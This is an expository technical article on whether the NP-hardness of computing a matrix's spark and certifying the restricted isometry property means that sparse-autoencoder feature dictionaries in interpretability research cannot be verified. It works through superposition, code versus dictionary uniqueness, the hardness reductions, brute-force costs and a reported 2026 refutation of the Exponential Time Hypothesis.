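# Does NP-hardness mean that an interpretability feature dictionary cannot be verified?

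## What is a feature dictionary, and what would verifying one mean?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. When a language model processes a text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single position in the list, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger catalogue, hoping that each direction stands for one concept. They call the directions features and the catalogue a feature dictionary.

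A different dictionary might describe the same activations just as well, and then it would be unclear which of the two, if either, describes the model. Classical results on sparse representation give a condition that rules out one kind of ambiguity, but checking this condition is NP-hard. This means no efficient method can work on every dictionary unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Whether this makes a feature dictionary impossible to verify depends on what NP-hardness rules out and on what is being verified, which could be any of at least three different claims.

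### Why there are more features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, yet a language model seems to represent far more concepts than any of its layers has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents concepts as directions that overlap slightly, which works because few concepts are active at once. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word embeddings that predate its demonstration in toy networks.

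*Math for AI safety* (2026) uses five unit vectors, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, to illustrate interference between features. If two neighbouring features are each active with strength 1, the activation is the sum of their vectors, and measuring it along one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31, which is the cosine of 72 degrees, is interference from the neighbour. Interference is much milder in high dimensions, because for any fixed tolerance, the number of directions whose pairwise cosines stay below it grows exponentially with the dimension.

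Neurons that respond to several concepts do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Using a dictionary with more columns than dimensions therefore rests on a modelling hypothesis, and a fairly well supported one.

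### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

Write x for an activation with d entries and D for the dictionary, a matrix with d rows and m columns a₁, …, aₘ, each of length one. The model is

x ≈ Dz = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where the sparse code z lists the strength of every feature and has at most k nonzero entries. The features with nonzero strength form the support of the code. When m exceeds d, the dictionary is overcomplete.

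If D were known, finding z would be a standard task in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. For a language model, D is unknown, so researchers must infer the dictionary and the codes together from recorded activations. This problem is called dictionary learning.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for doing this at scale. Its encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation x, multiplies the result by a matrix W, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero: z = TopK(W(x − b)). Its decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b. Training adjusts W, D and b step by step to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over a large number of activations. Some variants replace the limit of k with a penalty that grows as z becomes less sparse. In either case, the columns of D are the feature dictionary.

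For example, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) trains such SAEs on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, as it reads a large public collection of text. The activations have d = 768 dimensions and the dictionary has m = 4096 features, more than five per dimension. Each input activates k = 40 features, about 1% of the dictionary. After 512 million tokens, the standard version had an average squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length one, so the reconstruction still missed about a sixth of the squared length.

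### Three claims under one word

A fixed dictionary D has *code uniqueness* when no activation has two different k-sparse codes in D. A lack of uniqueness is easy to overlook because the encoder always outputs one code, even if another set of 40 features could have rebuilt the activation equally well. In that case, the statement "this feature was active on this input" mostly describes which code the encoder selected, rather than the activation itself.

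*Dictionary uniqueness* holds when no dictionary other than D fits the same data as sparsely and as well, apart from those that list D's columns in another order or at another scale. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem that gives conditions for uniqueness. For given m and k, there is a collection of k·C(m, k)² sparse codes such that two dictionaries must agree up to order and scale if both have unique k-sparse codes and both reproduce exactly the data that the collection generates. Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k features out of m. At m = 4096 and k = 40, the collection has about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ members. That many codes are sufficient and may be far more than necessary, but a training run of half a billion tokens falls far short of that number.

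Code uniqueness and dictionary uniqueness do not imply each other. Suppose the data are all the points of a plane, k = 2, and the dictionary consists of the two coordinate axes. Every point then has exactly one code, but any rotated pair of axes fits the data equally well, so the dictionary is not unique. Conversely, Nelson and colleagues prove that there are dictionaries which every training run could recover perfectly but which would still admit two equally accurate encoders whose supports differ with nonzero probability, though the theorem does not quantify that probability. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) likewise shows that some or all of a dictionary's columns can be recoverable from noisy data even when its codes fail the standard uniqueness condition. The distinction matters for the complexity question because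 the best-known hardness results concern the condition for code uniqueness, whereas comparisons between SAEs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training, bear on dictionary uniqueness.

The remaining claim is that *the network itself computes with these features*. Linear algebra on D alone cannot establish this, because an SAE might find a coordinate system that describes activations conveniently but that later layers don't use. The usual test is an intervention. In activation patching, for instance, researchers overwrite the part of an activation that lies along one direction with its value from a different input, then measure whether the model's behaviour changes. *Math for AI safety* cites an experiment on several public chat models in which one direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on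 or off. This result supports the claim that the models use the direction, and it doesn't depend on a theorem that a dictionary is unique.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features along similar lines, from "some decoder can read this value" through "we have recovered the direction itself" to "the explanation predicts behaviour it was not fitted to". They warn against assuming that each grade implies the ones below it.

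### What "canonical" adds

Many interpretability researchers have hoped for a dictionary that is not only unique but canonical. The field now uses the definition from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), in which a set of units is canonical if it is unique, complete (no necessary feature is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones).

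"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested completeness and atomicity directly. In one experiment, the researchers trained eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. They then added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, which is good evidence that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The experiment cannot show this for the largest dictionary, since there was no larger one to take features from. In another experiment, they trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which suggests that the original feature was not atomic.

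Both results concern properties that a uniqueness proof would not cover. An SAE could have a provably unique dictionary and still not be canonical, as the colour-and-shape example below shows.

### Spark, coherence and the restricted isometry property

The condition behind the NP-hardness remark uses the *spark* of a matrix, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. In symbols,

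spark(D) = min { ‖h‖₀ : Dh = 0, h ≠ 0 },

where ‖h‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of h. The name resembles "rank" on purpose. As Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, note, the rank is the largest number of independent columns and is easy to compute, while finding the spark calls for a search through subsets of columns.

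Every k-sparse code is unique exactly when spark(D) > 2k. To see that this condition is sufficient, suppose Dz = Dz′, where z and z′ each have at most k nonzero entries. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so if spark(D) > 2k, z must equal z′.

*Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) also proves the converse. If Dh = 0 for some nonzero h with at most 2k nonzero entries, then h can be written as z − z′, where z and z′ each have at most k nonzero entries. These two codes differ but produce the same activation, since Dz = Dz′.

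A small example is the dictionary in the plane with columns e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and (e₁ + e₂)/√2. No two columns are parallel, and any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. By the criterion, codes are unique for k = 1, which requires a spark above 2, but not for k = 2, which requires a spark above 4. For example, the activation (1, 1) has the code (1, 1, 0), which uses the first two features, and the code (0, 0, √2), which uses only the third. The dictionary maps their difference, (1, 1, −√2), to zero.

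An example from Leask and colleagues shows how little the criterion reveals about atomicity. In it, activations encode one coloured shape at a time, with three colours and three shapes, each on its own perpendicular direction. A dictionary of six features (red, square and so on) describes every input with two active features. A dictionary of nine combined features (blue square, red circle and so on) needs only one, so pressure towards sparsity favours it. The nine-feature dictionary has a spark of 4, because blue square plus red circle equals blue circle plus red square and no smaller set of its features is dependent. It therefore passes the spark test at k = 1, although each of its features is a compound.

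For the Pythia dictionary, 2k = 80, so the criterion requires every set of 80 of the 4096 columns to be linearly independent. The spark can be as large as d + 1 = 769, well above 80, and a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers attains this maximum with probability 1. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states that at maximal spark, every solution with fewer than (d + 1)/2 nonzero entries is unique, which here means up to 384 active features. But an SAE's columns are learned in training, and nothing makes them independent random draws. Checking every subset is infeasible because there are about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80.

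The spark criterion allows feature strengths of either sign, but standard SAE codes contain only positive ones. For positive codes, a spark above 2k is still sufficient but no longer necessary. For example, a dictionary that contains a column and its exact opposite has spark 2, yet that pair cannot make two different positive one-feature codes produce the same vector. This has some practical relevance because trained dictionaries often contain nearly opposite pairs.

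*Mutual coherence* is a much cruder quantity. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different columns, and for columns of length one

μ(D) = max over i ≠ j of |⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩|.

In the three-column example, the coherence is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Computing it for the Pythia dictionary takes about 8.4 million inner products, which a laptop can do in moments. Coherence measures only pairs of columns, but a dependency may involve 80 columns, no two of which are especially close. Coherence does give a lower bound on the spark, though often a weak one.

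The *restricted isometry property* (RIP) asks that the dictionary nearly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. D has the RIP of order s with constant δ, where 0 < δ < 1, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s nonzero entries. With s = 2k this implies a spark above 2k, since a nonzero 2k-sparse vector can no longer go to zero. The three-column dictionary has the property at order 2, with δ about 0.71, and loses it at order 3, where the vector (1, 1, −√2) violates the lower bound.

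Spark deals only with exact ties, while the RIP also limits how far apart two codes can be when both reconstruct an activation approximately. Suppose two k-sparse codes, z and z′, each reconstruct an activation to within a distance ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, and the RIP's lower bound, applied to z − z′, gives ‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ). If ε and δ are both small, all good codes must be close to one another. For activations of length one, the Pythia SAE's average squared error corresponds to an ε of about 0.41, so the bound would allow the two codes to be 0.81 apart even if δ were zero. Knowing the spark exactly would therefore still leave considerable uncertainty about the codes this SAE produces.

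### P, NP and certificates

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with input size. P contains the questions that some algorithm always answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the proof is hard to find.

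Deciding whether D has a linearly dependent set of at most 2k columns is a problem in NP. If such a set exists, it is the proof, and Gaussian elimination confirms it. For the Pythia dictionary, the proof would be a list of at most 80 column numbers, and checking it would be a routine calculation on a matrix with 768 rows.

The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has a short, checkable proof. "Is the spark greater than 2k?" is in coNP because a set of at most 2k linearly dependent columns proves that the answer is no. Such a set, or the nonzero sparse vector that the dictionary maps to zero, is a *witness*, meaning a short object that proves a property fails. A *certificate* is evidence that the property holds. An exact certificate can never be wrong, and a probabilistic one has a stated chance of error.

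A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, in which case P would equal NP. Most researchers believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) proves that the question about small dependent sets is NP-hard.

The SAE literature now mostly mentions this result in passing. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the spark criterion and notes that computing spark is NP-hard and that practitioners often use substitute conditions instead. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) proposes that SAE users check after training whether the decoder's spark exceeds twice the sparsity. It also notes that computing spark is NP-hard, and adds that lower bounds from coherence remain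 easy to compute. NP-hardness concerns algorithms that must answer correctly for every matrix and every k, whereas someone who has just trained an SAE only has to check one matrix for one value of k.

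## What exactly is NP-hard, and what follows for one trained dictionary?

The inference from NP-hardness to unverifiable dictionaries usually takes up half a sentence. Written out, it runs as follows.

Premise 1: Computing the spark of a matrix is NP-hard.

Premise 2: Verifying that a feature dictionary is canonical requires checking its spark.

Conclusion: Nobody can verify that a feature dictionary is canonical.

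Premise 1 is a theorem. Premise 2 is false as it stands, because a canonical dictionary must also be complete and atomic, and a dictionary can pass the spark test without being atomic, as the coloured shapes example showed. A weaker premise is true when codes may have either sign, namely that checking code uniqueness means checking whether the spark exceeds 2k. With that premise, the argument would support at most the conclusion that nobody can verify code uniqueness. It would still need to show that the hardness of the general problem applies to the one matrix at hand.

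### What SAE papers conclude from the hardness

Recent papers that cite the theorem draw a more modest conclusion. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) names low mutual coherence and the RIP as the usual substitutes for the spark. The RIP is an odd choice, since certifying it is also NP-hard. The paper's coherence bound, μ(D)(k − 1) < 1, is too weak to guarantee unique codes, because the three-column dictionary in the plane satisfies it at k = 2, where its codes are not unique.

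Their main theorem avoids computing the spark by assuming that the true dictionary, the one that generated the data, has a spark above 2k. Under that assumption and some conditions on the codes, every minimiser of their training objective is the true dictionary, with its features in order of frequency. They tested the method on synthetic data generated from 100 random columns in 80 dimensions, with 5 features active at a time, where the spark assumption almost certainly holds. Standard SAEs still recovered the dictionary poorly. After the best matching of learned to true columns, their average cosine similarity was 0.48, against 0.81 for the new method. A spark condition can therefore help to show that only one dictionary is optimal, but it doesn't show that training has found that dictionary.

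*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* recommends checking the decoder's spark after training. According to the paper, a model whose spark exceeds 2k is identifiable within a certain class, meaning that any other model in the class that produces the same distribution of activations has the same features, up to order and scale. The class contains only models that reproduce activations exactly, have a spark above 2k, and give every combination of up to k features some chance of occurring. The Pythia SAE does not reconstruct activations exactly, and it seems very unlikely that every set of 40 of its features could occur together in some text. Passing the check would therefore be a good sign about the decoder, but it would fall well short of showing that the dictionary is unique.

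Both papers sensibly treat the theorem as a reason to look for an easier test, and neither concludes that verification is impossible. How strong that reason is depends on where the hardness comes from.

### Why computing the spark is NP-hard

For years, researchers in compressed sensing repeated that the spark is NP-hard to compute without giving a proof or a reference. Tillmann and Pfetsch found that the field had overlooked an earlier proof for a special case, which Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, credit to Leonid Khachiyan. That proof covers the problem of deciding whether a matrix with d rows has d linearly dependent columns. For the Pythia dictionary, this would involve sets of 768 columns, whereas code uniqueness at k = 40 depends on sets of 80. Tillmann and Pfetsch's theorem also covers sets smaller than the number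 of rows.

The proof is a reduction, a procedure that converts every instance of a problem already known to be hard into a matrix whose spark gives the answer. That problem is deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which share an edge, and a clique of size q is a set of q vertices in which every pair shares an edge. The clique problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.

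We might ask whether a graph with 10 vertices and 20 edges contains a clique of size 5. The matrix has one column for each edge, and its first ten rows represent the vertices. In those rows, each edge's column has a 1 for each of its two endpoints and a 0 for the other eight vertices. These ten rows are the graph's incidence matrix.

A clique of size 5 has 10 edges. The columns for these edges have nonzero entries in only five vertex rows, so they span at most five dimensions and must be linearly dependent. But the incidence matrix is not enough by itself, because graphs without such a clique usually contain small dependent sets too. For example, if four edges form a square, the columns for two opposite sides have the same sum as the columns for the other two.

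To remove these unwanted dependencies, Tillmann and Pfetsch add q(q − 1)/2 − q − 1 further rows, which is four rows when q = 5. The columns for a clique's ten edges now have nonzero entries in only nine rows, five for the vertices and four new ones, so they must be dependent. Any other ten edges touch at least six vertices, because five vertices can have ten edges only if they form a clique. A counting argument shows that the vertex rows of these ten columns have rank at least six. If the four new rows are independent of the vertex rows and of each other, the total rank is ten, so the columns are independent. A similar count shows that any set of fewer than ten columns is independent. The matrix therefore has spark 10 if the graph contains the clique and a larger spark if it does not.

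The reduction works only if the new rows are chosen well. Random entries would work with probability 1, but this reduction has to be deterministic and correct for every graph. The idea of reducing from cliques goes back to Larry Stockmeyer and appeared in a 1983 doctoral thesis, which used "generic" matrices without specifying their entries. Tillmann and Pfetsch specify the entries by numbering the edges from 1 to 20 and filling the new rows with powers of consecutive large integers, so the column of edge e contains U^(e−1), (U+1)^(e−1), (U+2)^(e−1) and (U+3)^(e−1). A matrix with this pattern is called a Vandermonde matrix.

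The columns in question are independent if a certain determinant is not zero, and a large enough U guarantees this. The determinant is a polynomial in U with integer coefficients, and a bound by Cauchy limits how large the roots of a polynomial can be, given the size of its coefficients. Any U above that bound therefore makes the determinant nonzero. Tillmann and Pfetsch take U = q^(2q²E) + 1, where E is the number of edges. In the example this is 5^1000 + 1, which has 699 digits, and the largest entry of the matrix has more than 13,000 digits. The number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, so a computer can still write down the matrix in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for the spark would therefore give a fast algorithm for finding cliques, and so for every problem in NP.

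### From the spark to the restricted isometry property

The same paper also proves that deciding whether a matrix has full spark is coNP-complete. A matrix with d rows has full spark if its spark is d + 1, the maximum. Being coNP-complete puts the problem among the hardest in coNP, which suggests that a "yes" has no short proof in general. For the Pythia dictionary, full spark is far more than code uniqueness at k = 40 requires.

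The other question is whether a matrix has the RIP of order s with some constant δ below 1. Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that this is coNP-complete too. Scaling a matrix down until it lengthens no vector does not change its spark. The upper half of the RIP then holds automatically, and the lower half holds for some δ below 1 exactly when the matrix maps no nonzero s-sparse vector to zero, which is the spark condition.

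The RIP is normally used with a particular δ in mind. Certifying it for a given matrix, order and δ is NP-hard, as Tillmann and Pfetsch and, independently, Bandeira and colleagues proved. Their argument starts from a matrix with integer entries. If every s columns are independent, the determinant of the table of inner products between any s of them is a positive integer, so it is at least 1. The determinant is also the product of the table's eigenvalues. None of these can exceed a known limit, so the smallest cannot be arbitrarily close to zero. There is therefore a computable η > 0 such that the matrix, after the same shrinking as before, either maps some nonzero s-sparse vector to zero or preserves at least a fraction η of the squared length of every s-sparse vector. A test for the RIP with δ = 1 − η would thus reveal whether the spark exceeds s.

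But for a matrix with the dimensions of the Pythia dictionary, the η in Bandeira and colleagues' proof is below 2^(−15,000,000). This puts δ so close to 1 that the bound 2ε/√(1 − δ) on the distance between two good codes is too large to be informative. Tillmann and Pfetsch acknowledge that the δ in these proofs is far from any value that would guarantee sparse recovery, and they leave the complexity for useful values open. So for several years the hardness theorems did not cover the RIP at useful values of δ.

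### Approximate answers and ordinary numbers

Weed (2018), in *Approximately Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property Is Hard*, closed this gap. The theorem holds for every δ between 0 and 1, and it concerns a task that looks much easier than exact certification. For suitable constants λ₁ and λ₂, both greater than 1, the algorithm has to tell apart two kinds of matrix:

- matrices that have the RIP of order s with constant δ;
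- matrices that lack it even at the lower order s/λ₁ and with the more lenient constant λ₂δ.

On a matrix of neither kind, any answer will do. Even this task is NP-hard.

The reduction starts from a logic puzzle in which each clause contains up to three variables and is satisfied if exactly one of them is true. The PCP theorem, a result on the hardness of approximation, implies that for some fixed fraction below 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause from puzzles in which no assignment satisfies more than that fraction of the clauses. Weed converts a puzzle with n variables into a matrix with 3n columns, and each assignment corresponds to a vector with 2n nonzero entries. If an assignment satisfies every clause, multiplying its vector by the matrix reduces the vector's squared length to exactly half. If no assignment satisfies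 more than the fixed fraction, every vector with up to slightly more than 2n nonzero entries keeps at least (1 + c)/2 of its squared length, for a fixed c > 0. A method that could distinguish these two kinds of matrix could therefore distinguish the two kinds of puzzle.

This theorem also shows that the hardness does not depend on numbers with thousands of digits, because the entries of Weed's matrices are fixed fractions whose size does not grow with the matrix. The lower half of the RIP is the hard part to check. It limits how much the matrix can shrink a sparse vector, so it is the half that matters for uniqueness.

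Tillmann and Pfetsch had already given part of the answer by proving that some related problems are strongly NP-hard, meaning they stay NP-hard even when the numbers in the input are small (bounded by a polynomial in the input's length). They show that computing the best possible RIP constant is strongly NP-hard. In their construction, though, the constant depends on how much the matrix lengthens sparse vectors, so this result has little bearing on uniqueness. More relevant to interpretability is their proof that finding the smallest minimal dependent set that contains a given column is strongly NP-hard. For an SAE, this means finding the fewest other features whose weighted sum exactly reproduces a given feature. They leave open whether computing the spark itself is strongly NP-hard.

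Weed's theorem does not rule out every approximate method of certifying a dictionary. It guarantees that the task is hard for some constants λ₁ and λ₂, but these may be only slightly greater than 1. An efficient method that underestimates the permissible sparsity by a factor of ten, for example, would not contradict the theorem. Computable lower bounds on the spark can likewise exist, because a bound may be correct for every matrix but too weak to be useful for some.

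### Finding the sparsest dictionary

All these theorems take the dictionary as given. Whether a dictionary is unique also depends on the alternatives to it, so results about finding a dictionary are relevant too. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, considers how to find a dictionary of a given size, together with codes, that reproduces a set of data vectors exactly with the fewest nonzero code entries in total. If the dictionary may have as many columns as there are data vectors, the problem is trivial, because the data can serve as their own dictionary. With 4096 columns and half a billion tokens, an SAE is far from that case.

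The problem is strongly NP-hard even when the dictionary is square, with as many columns as dimensions, so overcompleteness does not cause the difficulty. Learning a square dictionary, which here is an invertible matrix, means finding the change of coordinates that turns as many entries of a data table as possible into zeros. Earlier work proved that problem NP-hard by a reduction from max cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The proof works even when the data contain only zeros and ones.

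Finding a nearly optimal dictionary is also hard in the worst case. Tillmann shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2^((log d)^(1−ε)) of the optimum, for any ε > 0. This factor grows faster than every power of log d. The result assumes that some problems in NP have no quasi-polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose running time is N raised to a power of log N for inputs of size N. This assumption is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

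*Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) gives a different NP-hardness proof, by reduction from the densest cut problem. Alongside the hardness proof, the paper presents practical learning algorithms that provably converge to stationary points, where no small adjustment brings a first-order improvement. In simulations, these algorithms removed noise from images about as well as K-SVD, a standard method.

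SAE training differs from Tillmann's problem because it fixes k and minimises squared error, instead of requiring exact reconstruction with the fewest nonzero entries. The theorem is still a reason not to assume that training has found the best dictionary, and the synthetic experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that this concern matters in practice. The theorem does not imply that checking a proposed dictionary is equally hard. As Tillmann points out, nobody knows whether the yes-or-no version of the learning problem belongs to NP.

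### From every matrix to one matrix

If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm for computing the spark gives a wrong answer, or none, on at least one matrix. Different algorithms may fail on different matrices, so each matrix could still be easy for some algorithm. In a trivial sense, each one is. If one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them gives the correct answer to whether the Pythia dictionary has unique 40-sparse codes.

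The output of such a program would not be accepted as verification, because it does not depend on the dictionary. A researcher needs a reason to believe the answer, and NP-hardness does not determine how long a convincing reason must be for one particular matrix. It therefore does not follow from NP-hardness that a particular dictionary cannot be verified, even if we replace "canonical" with "has unique codes".

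For some matrices, independence has a very short proof. If all columns are perpendicular to each other, as in the six-feature dictionary of colours and shapes, they are independent, and checking their inner products is enough to show this. Bandeira and colleagues note that their theorem is a worst-case result and does not exclude matrices whose RIP is easy to verify, for instance through coherence when the order is small. Tillmann and Pfetsch likewise write that hardness need not exclude algorithms that are efficient in practice.

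Whether trained decoders are among the easy matrices is an empirical question. A close resemblance to the matrices in the hardness proofs would be a reason for pessimism, but trained decoders do not closely resemble the matrices in the clique construction. Rescaling columns does not change the spark, so one can divide each column of the 14-by-20 example by its length to match the unit-length columns of an SAE decoder. In every column except the first, the four Vandermonde entries then agree to hundreds of decimal places, and the nonzero entries that record the graph shrink to less than 10⁻⁶⁹⁹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round those tiny entries to zero and erase the graph.

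Weed's matrices are a better comparison because their entries are of ordinary size. They are still highly structured, with large blocks of zeros and scaled identity matrices. In the main construction, the vectors that determine the answer have nonzero entries in two thirds of the columns. For the Pythia dictionary, the corresponding proportion is 80 out of 4096, or about 2%. Trained decoders may still be hard to check, since one could contain a dependent set of 80 columns that no simple statistic reveals. The worst-case theorems don't show how likely this is.

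### How far brute force gets

Testing every set of 2k columns for linear dependence gives the correct answer for any matrix. Smaller sets need no separate test, because adding columns to a dependent set leaves it dependent. The Pythia dictionary has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 2k columns, and each test takes about 5 million multiplications. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ multiplications per second would need on the order of 10¹⁵⁸ seconds to test them all, whereas the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

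For a fixed k, the number of sets is a polynomial in m, so the spark and RIP questions can be solved in polynomial time, as Tillmann and Pfetsch note. In this sense, a researcher who only uses k = 40 does not face an NP-hard problem. But the polynomial has degree 80, so doubling the number of features multiplies the work by about 10²⁴. The following figures assume the same dictionary and machine.

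| Active features k | Columns per set | Number of sets | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8.4 million | far below a second |
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 × 10¹³ | under a second |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | two days |
| 4 | 8 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3,000 years |
| 40 | 80 | 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ | 10¹⁵¹ years |

Exhaustive search thus becomes impractical at k = 4, a tenth of the sparsity that the SAE uses. This limit applies only to that method. Tillmann and Pfetsch mention procedures that sometimes beat enumeration, for example by using the fact that the best RIP constant cannot decrease as the order increases, but none that guarantees an improvement. The practical obstacle for the Pythia dictionary is therefore the lack of a good exact method at k = 40, and the NP-hardness theorem explains why nobody should expect one that works for all matrices.

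### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, there was a stronger argument that no algorithm could do much better than brute force. It relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is about 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. This is much stronger than P ≠ NP, which implies only that no polynomial number of steps is enough.

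ETH is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the Computational Complexity blog, reports that OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time is, up to a polynomial factor, 2 raised to a constant times n log log n/√(log n). This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which ETH ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input. Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

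Many lower bounds on running time assumed ETH and have now lost their support, including one that bears directly on the spark. Fortnow's post lists the result that, if ETH holds, no algorithm can find a clique of size q in a graph with N vertices in time f(q)·N^(o(q)), for any function f. Trying all sets of q vertices takes about N^q steps, so under ETH the exponent of brute force was essentially the best possible. Tillmann and Pfetsch's reduction turns a clique of size q into a dependent set of q(q − 1)/2 columns. ETH therefore also implied that the time to find s dependent columns among m must grow roughly like m raised to a multiple of √s, even for algorithms designed for small s. Losing ETH removes this reason for thinking that no faster algorithm for the spark exists, but it does not supply such an algorithm.

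The new algorithm has changed nothing in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that even the faster version searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. A 3-SAT formula encoding the spark question for the Pythia dictionary would be far below that threshold, so the algorithm would try every assignment. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he expects no variant will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique that existing programs use to solve SAT problems. Those programs are useful even though SAT is NP-complete, which is another example of how little we may learn from a worst-case theorem about the inputs that people care about.

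The NP-hardness theorems still hold. The reduction from cliques to the spark does not depend on ETH, and the conclusion that no polynomial-time algorithm exists requires only P ≠ NP. Tillmann's result on approximate dictionary learning also stands, since the new running time is still far above quasi-polynomial. P versus NP remains open. Wide belief in a conjecture is weaker evidence than it seemed before October, but P ≠ NP has more support than the narrower conjectures about running times. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) compares it with the conjecture that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, requires roughly quadratic time. The conjectured hardness of some 15 to 20 problems depends on that conjecture. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT, by contrast, would give one for every problem in NP, and the post presents this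 as a better reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists than the long record of failed attempts.

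## Why is non-uniqueness easier to prove than uniqueness?

The NP-hardness theorems limit algorithms that must decide whether codes are unique. Refuting uniqueness takes only one nonzero vector h with at most 2k nonzero entries such that Dh = 0. For the Pythia dictionary, computing Dh takes at most 80 × 768 = 61,440 multiplications, however h was found. A proof of uniqueness has to rule out such an h for all 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 columns.

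### What a witness looks like

The spark criterion works because any nonzero vector h that has at most 2k nonzero entries and that the dictionary maps to zero is the difference between two k-sparse codes for the same activation. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candès and Tao, 2005) obtains the codes by splitting the nonzero entries of h into two halves and flipping the signs of one half, so the two codes have no features in common.

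For the positive codes of a standard SAE, h has to be split by sign, with the positive entries forming one code and the negative entries, with their signs flipped, forming the other. This works only if h has at most k entries of each sign. A dependency with 60 positive and 20 negative entries therefore refutes uniqueness at k = 40 for codes with entries of either sign, but not for positive codes. A column and its opposite are enough to refute uniqueness for positive codes whenever k is at least 2, because activating both at equal strength produces the same vector as activating neither. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, since always choosing the code with the smaller total strength would remove it.

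A witness shows that some vector has two codes, but that vector need not resemble any activation of Pythia-160M. Codes may still be unique for the activations that occur.

The witness that a dictionary D is not unique is a second dictionary D′, together with codes for the recorded activations. A checker confirms that each code has at most 40 nonzero entries, that the reconstruction error is no larger than before, and that D′ is not just D in a different order. One column of D′ whose absolute cosine with every column of D is below 1 is enough to prove the last point. Rebuilding 512 million activations from their codes takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ multiplications, far fewer than training the SAE. Training again with a different seed gives a candidate for D′, but if its error is slightly higher, someone has to decide how large a difference still counts as a tie. Proving that D is unique would require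 ruling out every other choice of the roughly 3.1 million numbers in the dictionary.

### Short proofs and coNP

Uniqueness might still have short proofs that avoid checking the sets one by one. It has such a proof when the dictionary's columns are perpendicular. But if every matrix with unique codes had one, NP would equal coNP.

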